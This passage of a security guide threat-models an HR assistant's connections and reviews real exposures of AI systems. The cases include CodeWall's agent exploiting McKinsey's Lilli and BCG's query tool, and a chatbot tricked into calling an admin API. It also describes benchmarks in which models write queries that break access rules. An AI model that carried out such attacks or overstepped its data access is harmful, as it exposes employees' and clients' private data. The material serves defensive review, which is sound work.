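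The support for the interaction method is mostly argument. Sion and colleagues rebuilt LINDDUN, a privacy checklist modelled on STRIDE, to cover interactions. Five kinds of source and destination pair, three positions in each (source, flow and destination) and seven threat types gave them 105 cells to consider. They added five entries to the old checklist and removed twelve. These were expert judgements, and they didn't test whether reviewers find more faults with the new version. They also acknowledge reports that the interaction method can generate more threats, although one of its purposes was to reduce the number. For missing authentication, however, the method adds little work on the HR assistant. The reviewer asks about a false caller nine times, once per flow, whereas the element method would have raised spoofing seven times.

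There are compromises between the two. Shostack includes a threat tree for spoofing a data flow, though he admits this is "at odds with" how people have taught the element method. He expects the results to overlap heavily with spoofing of the client. For each trust boundary, the AI Village threat model gives the element on either side its own table of strengths and weaknesses, and GTKlondike, in *Threat Modeling LLM Applications*, normally adds a table for the channel between them. The strengths column is useful because it makes a gap visible when nobody can name a control to write there.

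Software can do some of this work. In Microsoft's *Threat modeling tool*, rules generate threats based on the properties of a flow's source and target and on whether the flow crosses a boundary. One standard rule raises a cross-site scripting threat for any web server unless the diagram records that the server cleans both its input and its output. A similar rule for authentication would produce a warning if the diagram left authentication blank. But a rule that depends on a boundary crossing produces no warning if the reviewer has drawn F5 inside a single zone.

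With any method, a reviewer still has to judge the threats and can dismiss a real one for a bad reason. Microsoft's article on the element method, in its example of an application that calls an API, dismisses spoofing because "one caller is as good as another". That may well be true of a function that plays a sound. But for a tool that returns payroll rows, the reviewer is supposed to be testing that assumption, and accepting it means accepting the missing authentication.

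The reviewer can use the other letters of STRIDE to work out the consequences. A stranger who can pose as the orchestrator on F5 can read payroll rows (information disclosure) with the rights of the SQL tool's account (elevation of privilege). They can also submit very large queries (denial of service), and the data lake's log will record all of this as the SQL tool's activity (repudiation).

### Confirm it with a request

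A finding on paper may be wrong, because the SQL tool's developers might have added an undocumented check or removed a documented one. The reviewer checks the finding by sending requests, with the system owner's permission and with test records where possible. For manual detection, MITRE recommends threat modelling, penetration testing, and tools that record a live session and let the tester modify it.

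For F5, the reviewer first confirms that a harmless query from the orchestrator works, then sends the same query with no credential from an ordinary laptop on the company network. If rows come back, the tool has no authentication. If the connection fails, a firewall may have blocked the laptop before the query reached the tool, so the reviewer should repeat the test from a server that can reach it. An error message about faulty SQL is also a bad sign, because it suggests that the tool has begun to process a request with no credential.

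F6 needs a different test because the data lake does require a password. The reviewer reads the permissions of the SQL tool's account and runs a query to count the pay records the account can read. The count shows the extent of the account's access without revealing anyone's salary.

To test F7, the reviewer signs in as one test employee, records the request sent to the HR system, and resends it with a second test employee's number. If the second employee's leave balance comes back, the HR system accepted the number without checking that it belonged to the signed-in employee. The test needs two employees because a request with the signed-in employee's own number would succeed with or without that check.

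For F8, the reviewer creates a document that only managers may read, waits for the nightly job to copy it, and then searches for it as an ordinary test employee. The search should use the document's own wording, so that the reviewer doesn't mistake a poor match for a working permission check.

None of these tests should rely on the chat page alone. If a reviewer types "show me everyone's salary" and the model declines, the reviewer learns only how the model responded to that sentence on that occasion. The data lake never received a query, so the reviewer still doesn't know what it would have returned.

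### The HR assistant, row by row

Here is the completed table for the HR assistant. The caller and receiver share a column to save space.

| Flow | Credential | Who verifies it | Whose identity it carries | Most the receiver could return or change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1: employee → chat application | Company sign-in | Chat application | The employee | That employee's conversations |
| F2: chat application → orchestrator | Signed token from the sign-in | Orchestrator | The employee | An answer from any connected source |
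| F3: orchestrator → hosted model | API key | Model provider | The company | Generated text and tool requests |
| F4: orchestrator → document index | Service identity | Document index | The orchestrator | Every document in the index |
| F5: orchestrator → SQL tool | None ("internal network only") | Nobody | Nobody's | All payroll records, through F6 |
| F6: SQL tool → data lake | Service account password | Data lake | The SQL tool | All payroll records |
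| F7: orchestrator → HR system | API key, plus an employee number | HR system checks the key; nobody checks the number | The orchestrator, plus an unverified employee | Any employee's record |
| F8: nightly job → document index | Service identity | Document index | The nightly job | New or replaced documents, without their permissions |
| F9: orchestrator → log store | Write-only key | Log store | The orchestrator | New log entries |

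F5 stands out immediately. The reviewer finds the problem with F6 and F7 only in the identity column, where the employee's verified identity, present on F2, is missing from both.

A post on the Shostack + Friends Blog describes a trust boundary as the place where principals interact, a principal being a person or program with its own identity and rights. Its example is an API whose clients don't trust one another and whose server should probably keep their data separate. The employees who use the HR assistant are in the same position as those clients. They all reach the HR system through one orchestrator, so the HR system can keep their data separate only if it can identify which employee is making each request.

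The problem in F8 is harder to find because F8's authentication is sound. A reviewer can find it by starting at F4, where the index could return every document to the orchestrator. The orchestrator's filter relies on each document's permissions. A reviewer who traces those permissions back to their source reaches the nightly job, which copies the text but not the permissions.

A reviewer can also use the table to estimate how much data F6 exposes. Suppose the data lake holds 24 monthly pay records for each of the 8,000 employees.

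8,000 × 24 = 192,000 records that the SQL tool's account can read

192,000 − 24 = 191,976 records beyond what one employee is entitled to see

An employee who asks about their own pay is entitled to one in every 8,000 records that the account can read. A manager who may see their own pay and that of ten team members is entitled to 11 × 24 = 264 records, which leaves an excess of 191,736. For a contractor's laptop that reaches the SQL tool through F5, the entitlement is zero and the excess is the full 192,000.

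These figures are upper limits on exposure and don't measure how likely a leak is. A cap of 100 rows per query would slow someone down, but they could still reach the same total by sending 1,920 queries.

### Which entry in the catalogue?

F5 is a clear case of CWE-306, missing authentication for a critical function. MITRE attributes this weakness to an omission during design and rates its likelihood of exploitation as high. CWE-306 has been on MITRE's list of the 25 most dangerous software weaknesses every year from 2020 to 2025. In one of the entry's real examples, attackers exploited a workflow management product that by default accepted every API request without authentication.

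In the catalogue's hierarchy, CWE-306 falls under CWE-287, improper authentication, which covers failures to prove a claimed identity more generally. CWE-306 has two narrower entries under it. CWE-288 applies when a caller avoids the check by using another path, for example if the SQL tool required a password on its main port but left a debugging port open. CWE-322 applies when programs agree on an encryption key without establishing who is at the other end.

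The HR assistant's four faults do not all fit CWE-306, and MITRE warns against forcing a match. On F7, the HR system accepts an unproven claim about the employee, which fits CWE-287. F6 is harder to classify because the data lake does authenticate the SQL tool. However, Cornucopia's *Service Authentication* lists an OWASP requirement that services should not rely on unchanging passwords or shared accounts with privileged access, and maps it to CWE-287. The account's excessive rights also fit CWE-250, execution with unnecessary privileges. F8 is an authorization fault rather than an authentication fault. The index can identify the caller but no longer has the information to decide what that caller may read, so CWE-862, missing authorization, is closer.

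The labels matter because a developer who receives four tickets marked "missing authentication" may add an API key to each connection, which would help only with F5.

### Which fault comes first?

A reasonable order is F5, F6, F7, F8. The order depends on who could exploit each fault, how much they could reach and what else would have to go wrong.

F5 comes first because it requires the least of an attacker. Anyone with a machine on the company network, including a visitor or an intruder who has taken over a printer, can use it without a password and without the language model having to do anything. They gain the SQL tool's access to all 192,000 pay records. Hernan and colleagues' advice to match effort to exposure might have put this connection near the bottom, since it runs between two internal programs, but the final column of the table moves it to the top.

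F6 has the same reach, but someone needs a way in to exploit it. While F5 is open, anyone who reaches the tool can read payroll because of F6. After the company closes F5, an employee could still try to get the assistant to write a broader query than they are entitled to, and the data lake would run it. Closing F5 is the better first step, although there is a case for starting with F6 because a narrower account would reduce the damage from both faults. The assistant needs some access to payroll to answer legitimate questions, and a stranger can use whatever access remains until F5 is closed.

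F7 ranks below F6 because it exposes only one employee's record per request. The gap is not large, since employee numbers are usually easy to guess and a short program could try all 8,000. F7 also carries changes to records, so an attacker might alter a colleague's leave or bank details, whereas F6 would only let them read data. If the HR system accepts changes to bank details without a second check, a company could reasonably rank F7 above F6.

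F8 is last because it exposes documents rather than the payroll itself, and only those that match a search. But it is the fault most likely to cause harm without an attacker. An employee who asks how the company sets pay could receive the managers' guide to salary bands in the answer. The order assumes that the index holds fairly ordinary documents. If the nightly job copied disciplinary files or medical notes into it, F8 would belong near the top.

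## What can an outsider reach when a connection asks for no credentials?

F5 came first in the order of repairs for the HR assistant because anyone on the company network can query the assistant's SQL tool and get payroll rows back. Several organisations have had the same fault on connections exposed to the internet. What an outsider can get through an open connection depends mostly on the permissions of the program behind it.

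### McKinsey's Lilli

Lilli is an internal assistant that the consultancy McKinsey launched in 2023. Staff use it to chat, analyse documents and search more than 100,000 internal documents. Over 70% of the firm had adopted it by early 2026, and it handled more than 500,000 prompts a month, according to *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform* by CodeWall, a start-up that sells automated security testing. On 28 February 2026 CodeWall's AI agent attacked Lilli, starting with a domain name and no password.

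The agent found the documentation for Lilli's API on the open internet. The documentation described more than 200 endpoints, which are addresses that each accept one kind of request. Most of them required callers to authenticate, but 22 did not. One of the 22 saved users' searches to a database.

That endpoint also had a SQL injection flaw, which lets a caller change the command that a program sends to its database. Lilli's developers had guarded against the usual form of this flaw by keeping the values in a request separate from the command. But the program copied the field names into the command as plain text, so a caller could alter the command through the names. Error messages revealed details of the command, and after fifteen rounds of trial and error the agent was receiving live data. McKinsey's own scanners had missed the flaw.

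CodeWall says the agent could read and write the entire production database within two hours. Its founder, Paul Price, told the technology news site The Stack that the attack used $20 worth of AI tokens.

| What CodeWall says the agent could reach | Number |
|---|---|
| Chat messages, stored as plain text | 46.5 million |
| Document passages for retrieval | 3.68 million |
| Files, or at least their names | 728,000 |
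| AI assistants | 384,000 |
| Workspaces | 94,000 |
| User accounts | 57,000 |
| Model configurations and system prompts | 95 configurations |

The agent also combined the injection with a second flaw to read individual employees' search histories.

System prompts are standing instructions that set how a model behaves, what it refuses and how it cites its sources. Lilli's were in the same database, and the injection allowed writing as well as reading, so an attacker could have changed them without altering Lilli's code or releasing a new version. The changed prompts could have made Lilli skew its financial advice, or include confidential material in answers that consultants might then paste into client documents. CodeWall does not report changing any prompts.

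In a table like the HR assistant's, the last column for this endpoint should list everything the program's database account could read or change. A reviewer might have written "one new search record" instead, because the endpoint was only supposed to save searches. If the endpoint had used an account that could only add rows to the table of searches, the injection would have been far less useful.

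Authentication alone wouldn't have removed the injection flaw. Only McKinsey's staff could then have exploited it, but that is still about 40,000 people, most of whom have no legitimate reason to read every colleague's conversations.

### How much of the account holds up?

In its *Statement on strengthening safeguards within the Lilli tool* (2026), published on 11 March, McKinsey confirmed the vulnerability and said it had fixed it within hours. Its investigation, supported by an outside forensics firm, found "no evidence that client data or client confidential information were accessed" by the researcher or any other unauthorized party. According to CodeWall's timeline, McKinsey closed the open endpoints on 2 March, the day after CodeWall reported the flaw, and CodeWall published its account a week later. Price told The Stack that McKinsey's team had read and amended the post before publication.

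The numbers come from CodeWall, which has a commercial interest in reporting large ones. Its post ends with an invitation to potential customers. The Financial Times' *McKinsey rushes to fix AI system after hacker exposes flaws* reported that Price was the company's only employee.

An independent commentary, *CodeWall says it hacked McKinsey's AI platform* (2026), finds the flaw credible but the claimed scale not fully supported. CodeWall published no screenshots or other proof, and it did not distinguish the data its agent could have reached from the data the agent opened or copied. Both companies' accounts could be true if the agent counted the messages but read only a few. It could then truthfully report access to 46.5 million messages, even though investigators found no sign that it had read client material. The commentary also rejects CodeWall's claim that a changed prompt leaves no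 trail in the logs, because that depends on whether the company records changes to its database.

The amount of data within reach is the more useful figure for a threat model, and counting rows is a fair way to measure it. The reviewer of F6 counted pay records in the same way. For the people whose messages were in the database, whether anyone read them matters much more than how many were within reach.

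The 728,000 figure counts file names, and CodeWall has published no evidence that it opened the files. CodeWall lists "728,000 files", then says that the file names alone were sensitive and mentions a direct download address. The Stack described these as private files, and Wharton's *Two Early 2026 AI Exposures* (2026) as confidential ones. The Financial Times more precisely describes a list of 728,000 file names. A person close to McKinsey told the newspaper that the files themselves were stored separately and "never at risk". It is unclear whether the download addresses would have worked for a stranger, because the only denial comes from this unnamed source.

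Storing files separately protects only the original copies, because a retrieval system also keeps passages of their text in its index. CodeWall says 3.68 million such passages, drawn from decades of McKinsey's research, were readable. The HR assistant's document index could expose the guide to salary bands in the same way.

### A query tool in front of a data warehouse

An attacker needed a second flaw to reach the database through Lilli's open endpoint. A case at Boston Consulting Group (BCG), a rival consultancy, required no second flaw and is closer to F5. In CodeWall's *How We Hacked BCG's Data Warehouse*, the agent found public documentation for 372 endpoints on BCG's data and AI portal. Most were protected, but one accepted SQL queries from anyone and returned the results. It was an internal tool for analysts that was reachable from the internet.

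It connected to a warehouse with 3.17 trillion rows, by CodeWall's count. Some of the tables repeat monthly snapshots going back years, so the row count makes the harm look somewhat larger than it was. But the warehouse held 553 million individual job histories, pay data, purchase receipts and the names of 399 BCG employees matched to the client cases they worked on. Unlike the HR assistant's SQL tool, which can only read data, this tool's service account could also write to the warehouse, so a stranger could have altered the figures that BCG's consultants relied on.

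BCG declined to comment for CodeWall's post. According to a news summary in Rankiteo's *Bain & Company and Boston Consulting Group*, BCG said that the fault affected only an isolated warehouse of anonymised, public data and that it fixed the fault within hours. That timing is consistent with CodeWall's account, in which BCG closed the endpoint on 14 March, two days after the first notice and the same day it received the full evidence. BCG's description of the data is harder to reconcile with that account. Bought-in workforce statistics may well have been anonymised, but a list of named employees and their cases is neither anonymous nor public. CodeWall says it incorporated BCG's comments on several drafts, which is some reason to take the list seriously, although nobody outside the two companies has confirmed it.

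### An error page with a password in it

A stranger can also use an open connection to get credentials for connections that require them. In *We don't need to hack your AI Agent*, Rehme, Piontek and Marx describe how they tested a large organisation's assistant after reading about Lilli. They do not name the organisation, and they work for Security Research Labs, a consultancy that sells this kind of testing.

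The assistant's developers had left a debugging feature on. When the back end received a faulty request, it returned a detailed error page without checking who had sent the request. The page included the assistant's system prompt and the administrator's user name and password. With these, the researchers could read every conversation, open the files users had uploaded, and change the assistant's settings.

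The administrator's pages also displayed valid tokens that Microsoft's identity service had issued to staff when they signed in. With a single request, the researchers confirmed that one token let its holder look up the profile of anyone in the organisation, whose directory contained millions of accounts.

The administrators' login page and Microsoft's directory both checked credentials and received valid ones, so their rows in a flow table would have looked acceptable. The fault was in the row for the error page, and to spot it a reviewer would have had to include passwords among the things the receiver could return. Assistants tend to collect such secrets because they need access to documents, calendars and staff identities to be useful. In the HR assistant, the orchestrator holds the API key for the model provider and the key to the HR system, so an error page that printed its settings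 would open F7 to a stranger even after the company had closed F5.

### How common is it?

Two studies have scanned the internet for MCP servers. Zhou and colleagues started with 28,715 possible addresses and found 7,973 live servers, 40.55% of which let anyone use their tools without credentials. *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) tested 414 servers in July 2026 and found that 91.8% lacked OAuth.

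The two studies counted different things, so the second figure doesn't show that the problem has more than doubled. Padilla's 91.8% covers all servers without OAuth, including those that require a credential in the form of a fixed API key. Both studies published the numbers needed for a closer comparison.

| | Zhou and colleagues | Padilla |
|---|---|---|
| Servers that require no credential | 3,233 of 7,973 (40.5%) | 106 of 464 (22.8%) |
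| Servers without OAuth, including those with a fixed key | 5,545 of 7,973 (69.5%) | 380 of 414 (91.8%) |

Padilla's share is the lower of the two on the question that matters for F5. It comes from the only one of four scans for which Padilla reported servers without credentials separately. Later in the paper, Padilla calls the 91.8% "unauthenticated", which is too strong, although some of the fixed keys were empty or easy to guess and so gave little protection.

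The samples differ as well. Padilla excluded servers that rejected the test requests, which would tend to remove well-protected servers and raise the 91.8% figure. Zhou and colleagues relied on two search engines for internet-connected devices, whereas Padilla also used software registries and directories of MCP servers. Neither percentage is a good estimate for MCP servers in general. Open servers are common, though, and OAuth does not make a server safe, since the OAuth setup can itself have flaws.

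*The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem* (Paganini, 2026) reports that researchers at Mysterium VPN found 36,769 exposed AI endpoints, only 2% of which had an HTTP authentication gate. The 2% applies only to endpoints already classed as exposed, not to AI systems as a whole.

Zhou and colleagues examined a random sample of the servers without authentication and found that most were tests or demonstrations with no apparent sensitive data. The exception was the customer database described earlier, now listed as CVE-2025-61510 in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. They don't give the sample size, so readers can't estimate how many of the other 3,232 open servers hold company data.

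Padilla's repeated scans also suggest that many servers are experiments. Three days after the third scan, 193 of its 464 servers (42%) had gone, but only 9 of the 41 that Padilla rated critical (22%) had. Padilla suspects that the dangerous ones last longer because people are using them for real work. The 640 servers that Padilla confirmed listed 687 tools for running operating system commands without authentication. Someone who can run commands on a machine can usually read whatever that machine can read, including stored passwords, so such a tool may expose a database that the developer never meant it to reach.

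Padilla blames the defaults more than individual developers. MCP was designed mainly for local programs, which the operating system protects from outsiders, and the standard tools for creating a network server don't turn authentication on by default. Elasticsearch and Redis, two widely used data stores, had the same problem in their early years. This explanation is plausible for MCP, but Lilli and the BCG portal required authentication on most of their endpoints, so someone had chosen to use it and missed a few.

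None of these scans could have found the fault on F5, because the HR assistant's SQL tool is on a private network that a scanner on the internet can't reach. Zhou and colleagues also exclude such networks from their threat model. The customer database was counted only because a second mistake had put it on the internet.

The share of open connections could be higher inside companies than on the internet, because company developers rely on the firewall. It could also be lower, because companies have sign-in systems that hobbyists lack and run fewer throwaway demonstrations. A company has to review its own flows to find its share.

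### When the only credential is a network address

The SQL tool's developers rely on the internal network for protection, so in effect they treat a caller's location as its credential. This fails when an internal program ends up on the internet, as happened with BCG's query tool and the exposed customer database.

The arrangement can also fail while the firewall works as intended. Many programs fetch web addresses on request, for example to preview a link. If an outsider can choose the address, they can pick one inside the company's network. The program then sends the request from its own machine, so the request appears to come from inside the network. Security engineers call this server-side request forgery.

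Suppose the company with the HR assistant also has a public careers site, where applicants can enter a link to their portfolio and see a preview. An applicant enters the internal address of the SQL tool instead. The firewall would block a connection from the applicant's laptop, but it allows one from the careers site's server, which fetches the link from inside the company network. The SQL tool accepts the request because it requires no credentials, and the careers site displays the reply as a preview.

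The attack might fail for other reasons. A preview feature can often send only simple requests, and the SQL tool may require queries in a particular format. The format would then block the outsider only by accident, and another internal tool may accept simple requests.

In automated tests, Padilla found signs of this flaw in 29 of the 414 servers, so that count is an estimate. One confirmed case was a document-processing server with a tool that fetched any address a caller supplied. Padilla pointed it at the cloud provider's metadata service, an internal service that gives a company's cloud machines their settings and often temporary credentials. The metadata service traditionally answered any request that came from the machine itself. The tool took 11.9 seconds to respond, compared with 0.3 seconds for a comparison request.

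Padilla concludes that the server could reach the metadata service and that its cloud credentials were therefore accessible. The delay is reasonable evidence that the server tried to connect, but weaker evidence that the credentials were accessible, because for ethical reasons Padilla did not retrieve the service's reply. The server's developer fixed the flaw by limiting the tool to approved sites.

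If the SQL tool required a key that only the orchestrator held, the request from the careers site would fail, even though it came from the right network. But the orchestrator would have to use the key only for requests made through its SQL tool connection. If it could also fetch links and attached the same key to every request, an employee could enter the SQL tool's address in the chat, and the tool would accept the orchestrator's request to fetch it.

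This changes the ranking of F5 slightly. The earlier estimate assumed an attacker needed a machine on the company network. With a program like the careers site on the same network, the attacker may need only a web browser. A reviewer should therefore look for programs that fetch addresses on behalf of outsiders, including ones unrelated to the assistant, and check whether they can reach the SQL tool.

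### Stores left open beside the model

Some exposures bypass the assistant's programs entirely because anyone can open the data store. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews found such a store at 302.ai, a service that offers many companies' AI models in one place. *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files, Including Private Chats* (Tech Times UK, 2026) reports that the store held 17.6 million files, including more than 144,000 chat logs with personal information. *302.ai Data Leak Exposes Private Chats and 17.6M Files* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that it also held business documents. *Security breach at AI aggregator exposes over 18 million files* (Fadilpašić, 2026) gives a slightly higher file count.

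Cybernews did not confirm any malicious access, but this is only mildly reassuring because a store that requires no credentials has no user names to record. Its owner may have only a list of network addresses, or no log of reads.

Sears had a similar exposure. According to Wharton, the security researcher Jeremiah Fowler found three databases without passwords in early 2026. They held 3.7 million transcripts from the chat and voice assistants of Sears's home repair business, and 1.4 million audio recordings. Some recordings ran for hours and had picked up household noise after the call ended. The assistants needed a customer's address and appliance details to arrange a repair, but the company had kept the whole conversation.

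A store can also require a login that anyone can create. 404 Media's *Massive AI Chat App Leaked Millions of Users' Private Conversations* describes an app that kept its data on Firebase, Google's platform for building apps. A misconfiguration let outsiders easily register as "authenticated" users and read the store. The researcher who found the flaw had access to 300 million messages from more than 25 million people. A flow table would have had entries for both the credential and its verifier, so the reviewer would also have had to ask who could obtain the credential.

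The HR assistant's log store on F9 holds the same kind of material as the 302.ai logs, including employees' questions about sick leave and pay. The key that the orchestrator needs to write to the store protects only writing, although it makes F9 look sound in the table. Support engineers read the logs over a connection that has no number in the drawing. If that connection requires no credentials, a stranger who finds the store can read every conversation in it.

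## What goes wrong when the data store knows the application but not the user?

Suppose the company fixes F5 by giving the orchestrator a key that the HR assistant's SQL tool checks. Strangers on the network can no longer query the tool, but the fault on F6 remains because the data lake still runs every query with the rights of the tool's service account, no matter who asked. The data an employee can see therefore depends entirely on the query the data lake receives.

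### The compiler that overwrote the bills

A program in the SQL tool's position is a confused deputy. Hardy named the problem in *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which describes an accident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare's customers could run a compiler and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also kept usage statistics in a file in its own directory, so Tymshare gave it permission to write to any file in that directory, including the company's billing records. One customer named the billing file as the place for the debugging output. The operating system let the compiler overwrite it because the compiler had permission to write there.

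Hardy considers the obvious repairs and rejects them. The compiler could refuse to write a customer's output to its own directory, but some people might have a legitimate reason to put it there. It could refuse the billing file by name, but someone would have to update the compiler whenever another sensitive file appeared. The underlying problem was that the compiler ran "with authority stemming from two sources", its own permission and the customer's, and had no way to specify which one to use.

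Hardy's solution is a capability, a reference that both identifies a file and grants permission to use it. Customers would give the compiler a capability for their output file, and a customer with no right to the billing file would have no capability for it. A delegated token works similarly for the HR assistant, because the request carries the user's rights.

Hardy also points out that the code was correct when the programmers wrote it and became wrong when someone gave the compiler the extra permission. The same could happen to the SQL tool. If the company had built it to answer questions about sales figures that all staff may see, a single shared account would have done no harm. The tool would have become a confused deputy once an administrator let that account read payroll, without any change to its code. A team that repeats its threat modelling only after code changes would miss this.

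### An honest question on F6

At Tymshare, the customer had to name a file they had no right to change. In the HR assistant, the model writes the query, so an employee can cause a leak by asking an innocent question.

A manager with ten team members might ask who on the team worked the most overtime last quarter. The payroll table has a column for department but none for team, so the model writes a query that selects the whole logistics department, 60 people including the manager. The orchestrator passes the query to the SQL tool, which sends it over F6 with the service account's password. The data lake confirms that the account may read overtime payments and returns the rows. The manager can now see the overtime of 49 people who don't report to them.

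The log shows an ordinary query from the SQL tool and no failed login. The orchestrator had verified the manager's identity on F2 but did not pass that identity on.

Ahmed lists wrong joins between tables and mixed-up identifiers among the typical errors of systems that generate SQL. If the data lake applied the manager's own rights, such an error would mostly produce a wrong or incomplete answer, but on F6 it does not apply them, so the error can also disclose other people's pay.

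A user who deliberately asks for more can get much further. AppSec Labs' *The Chatbot That Called Our Admin API* describes a customer-support chatbot whose model could write requests to a company's internal systems. A tester asked for their own account details and, in the same message, the full list of users. The model produced two requests, including one to an administrators' function that exports every user, and the server carried out both. AppSec Labs sells this kind of testing and does not name the client, so the case is best treated as an illustration.

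*Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (Huang, Dai and colleagues, 2026) analysed the code of 6,137 MCP servers. The systems behind such a server receive only the server's identity, so the server has to tell its callers apart. Of the servers analysed, 2,846 (46.4%) lacked authorization checks, reused an earlier authorization, or applied their checks inconsistently. Among servers for databases and storage, 9.2% had tools with no check, while 38.3% had tools with partial or inconsistent checks. A reviewer of a database connection should therefore confirm that checks are complete and consistent, as well as that they exist.

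The 46.4% is a poor estimate of the risk inside companies, because most of these servers were small open-source projects, and a server that one person runs on a laptop may never have a second caller. But some of the servers obtain authorization once and reuse it for later calls, a pattern that could undo a good repair. If the SQL tool stored the first manager's delegated token each morning and used it all day, the data lake would apply that manager's rights to everyone.

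### Checks in front of the data lake

As long as F6 uses the shared account, only the programs in front of the data lake can restrict a query to what the user may see. In Ahmed's 21-question experiment, the direct agent committed seven policy violations and the agent with staged checks committed none, which gives some idea of how much such programs can achieve.

The staged agent also reached the right outcome, which was sometimes a refusal, on 95% of the questions, compared with 43% for the direct agent. The direct agent never refused when it should have, and gave eight confidently wrong answers. According to Ahmed, most of the improvement came from a step that checked whether the system had enough information to answer. If a name matched two customers, for example, the staged agent stopped instead of picking one.

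With only 21 questions, zero violations would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 13%, even if the questions were a random sample. Ahmed also gave both agents the same ready-made interpretation of each question. This makes the comparison fairer but excludes mistakes like the one in the overtime example, where the model misinterpreted "team".

Sometimes a user is allowed to see only part of the data needed to answer a question. Suppose the manager asks how the team's overtime compares with that of the rest of the department. If the assistant silently drops the rows the manager isn't allowed to see, it will have few or no rows left to compare with. Ahmed suggests that the assistant refuse, answer the permitted part and explain what is missing, or ask the user to narrow the question. The explanation can also leak information, because an assistant that says it cannot open a colleague's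 disciplinary file reveals that the file exists.

### Permissions that do not survive copying

The record of who may read a document can disappear before anyone asks a question. The HR assistant's nightly job copies each document's text into the index without its permissions. Copying the permissions as well takes more work than one might expect, as shown by the instructions for a Microsoft search service that can index files from SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing platform.

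A SharePoint file often inherits its permissions from the folder, library or site that contains it. The indexing program works out which people and groups may read each file and stores a list of their identifiers with the text. When someone searches, the index returns only the entries whose list includes that person or one of their groups. If the program splits files into chunks, every chunk needs its own copy of the list. Microsoft warns that some of the service's optional processing features leave the permissions out.

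The indexing program can't use delegated access, so it needs its own application identity. This adds another service account that can read everything the program copies. Microsoft's *Propagating SharePoint Document Permissions to AI Search and RAG Pipelines* (2026), which describes a customer project, calls it a common mistake to give such a program read access to every site in the organisation. The project's engineers used a permission that starts with no access, and administrators then added sites one by one.

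Copied permissions also go out of date. The indexer picks up a change to a file's own permissions on its next run. But if someone changes a folder's permissions, the indexer does not automatically update the files that inherit them. Until an administrator requests a refresh, Microsoft says, the index "serves stale ACL data" (an ACL, or access control list, records who may use a file).

Suppose the HR assistant's nightly job copied permissions this way. A manager moves to a role without a team, and HR removes their access to the folder containing the salary-band guide. SharePoint stops showing them the guide, but the assistant could go on quoting it to them for months, even though the job runs every night. Removing them from the managers' group instead would probably have prevented this, because the index compares the stored groups with the user's current memberships at search time.

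Testing with a new document would not reveal this fault, because a new document arrives with the right permissions. To find it, the reviewer also has to remove a test employee's access to a folder, wait for the nightly job and search again. Some delay may be acceptable. In the customer project, the copying ran on a schedule and the customer agreed to a limited delay.

Even an index with correct permissions can expose documents if the application checks those permissions too late. *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), a survey of ways to protect retrieval systems, cites a finding that systems which fetch the best matches first and check permissions afterwards expose unauthorized text on 86.1% of queries. A high figure is unsurprising because a search by relevance ignores permissions. The forbidden text reaches the application before the filter removes it, and could then end up in a log or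 a cache.

Filtering late can also make answers worse. If the retriever fetches five passages and four come from the managers' guide, an ordinary employee is left with one, even if the passages ranked sixth and seventh would have answered the question.

### When several people read the answer

Sending the user's identity all the way to the data store would fix the overtime example, but only if the person asking is the only one who reads the answer. If the manager asks about overtime in a group chat, the data lake could correctly apply the manager's rights and the assistant would still show the figures to everyone in the chat.

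*Position* (Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues, 2025) proposes a stricter rule, called participant-aware access control. The assistant may use a piece of content only if everyone involved in the interaction may see it. The main example is an email assistant. When Alice asks it to draft a reply to Bob, it searches her mailbox and files, which contain things that Bob is not allowed to read. Under the rule, the assistant checks both people's permissions before it gives any text to the model, and Charlie's too if he is copied in. For a document that several people write together, it checks the permissions of everyone who can read the document.

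The rule can be very restrictive. The manager with ten team members may read 264 pay records. If one of the ten joins the chat, the only records that both may see are the team member's own 24. If someone from another team also joins, there are no records that all three may see. This is the right result for salaries, but it would also stop a manager from deliberately sharing a total. Bhatt and colleagues allow for this when the user reviews a draft before sending it, because the assistant can then ask for consent. If the assistant sends messages by itself, it has to leave out the restricted content.

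Bhatt and colleagues apply the same rule to fine-tuning, in which a company trains an existing model further on its own documents. What the model learns about pay policy from HR files may come out in an answer to someone with no right to read them, and a filter cannot reliably trace the answer back to those files. They would therefore give a fine-tuned model only to people who may read every document in its training data. Each restricted document added can shrink that group, so a model trained on everything might have almost no permitted users. Their method looks for a large set of documents and a large set of people such that every person in the set may read every document. Microsoft, where they all work, has built an initial version of the method into its Copilot Tuning product.

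An assistant with a long-term memory faces the same problem across conversations. Liu (2026), in *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory*, labels each remembered item with the people who were present when the assistant recorded it. The assistant can use the item later only if everyone present at that point is on the list, unless someone has explicitly widened access to it. A summary of several conversations is labelled only with the people who were present in all of them. If the software can't establish who is present, it uses only public items.

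Liu tested this on 10,000 generated conversation histories. A memory that searched by relevance alone put forbidden items into 82% of the prompts it assembled, while the labelled versions put none into 200,000 prompts. That result more or less follows from the design, provided the software identifies everyone correctly. The labelled memory also found more of what people were entitled to see, because forbidden items no longer took up places among the five results the search returned.

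### Can the model decide who may see what?

A company can't rely on the model to respect a person's rights just by telling it who is asking, though this would be a convenient way to keep the shared account.

Fei and Yang (2026) tested a simple form of this in *Benchmarking Text-to-SQL under Role-Based Access Control*. They took three existing sets of database questions and invented plausible job roles for each database. They then gave the model 21,502 combinations of a question and a role's permissions, and for each one it had to write a permitted query or refuse. OpenAI's GPT-5 broke the rules in 2.6% of cases on the easiest set and 17.8% on the hardest. Several small open models broke them in more than 65% of cases on the middle set. Violations became more frequent as questions required more tables.

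Fei and Yang also tried hiding the forbidden columns from the model. This helped some of the weaker models a little, but GPT-5 mini got worse, going from 12.7% to 26.8%. It often guessed at hidden columns or built an answer from the remaining ones when it should have refused. Fine-tuning reduced one open model's violations from about 50% to 6% on the easiest set, but the model then refused many questions it should have answered. Fei and Yang conclude that the database should keep enforcing the rules.

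Those models date from 2025 or earlier. *DEPUTYBENCH* (Zhao and Lin, 2026) tested 11 configurations of newer models on a harder version of the problem. The model isn't told the user's rights and has to find out from company records, some of which are restricted, whether a request is permitted.

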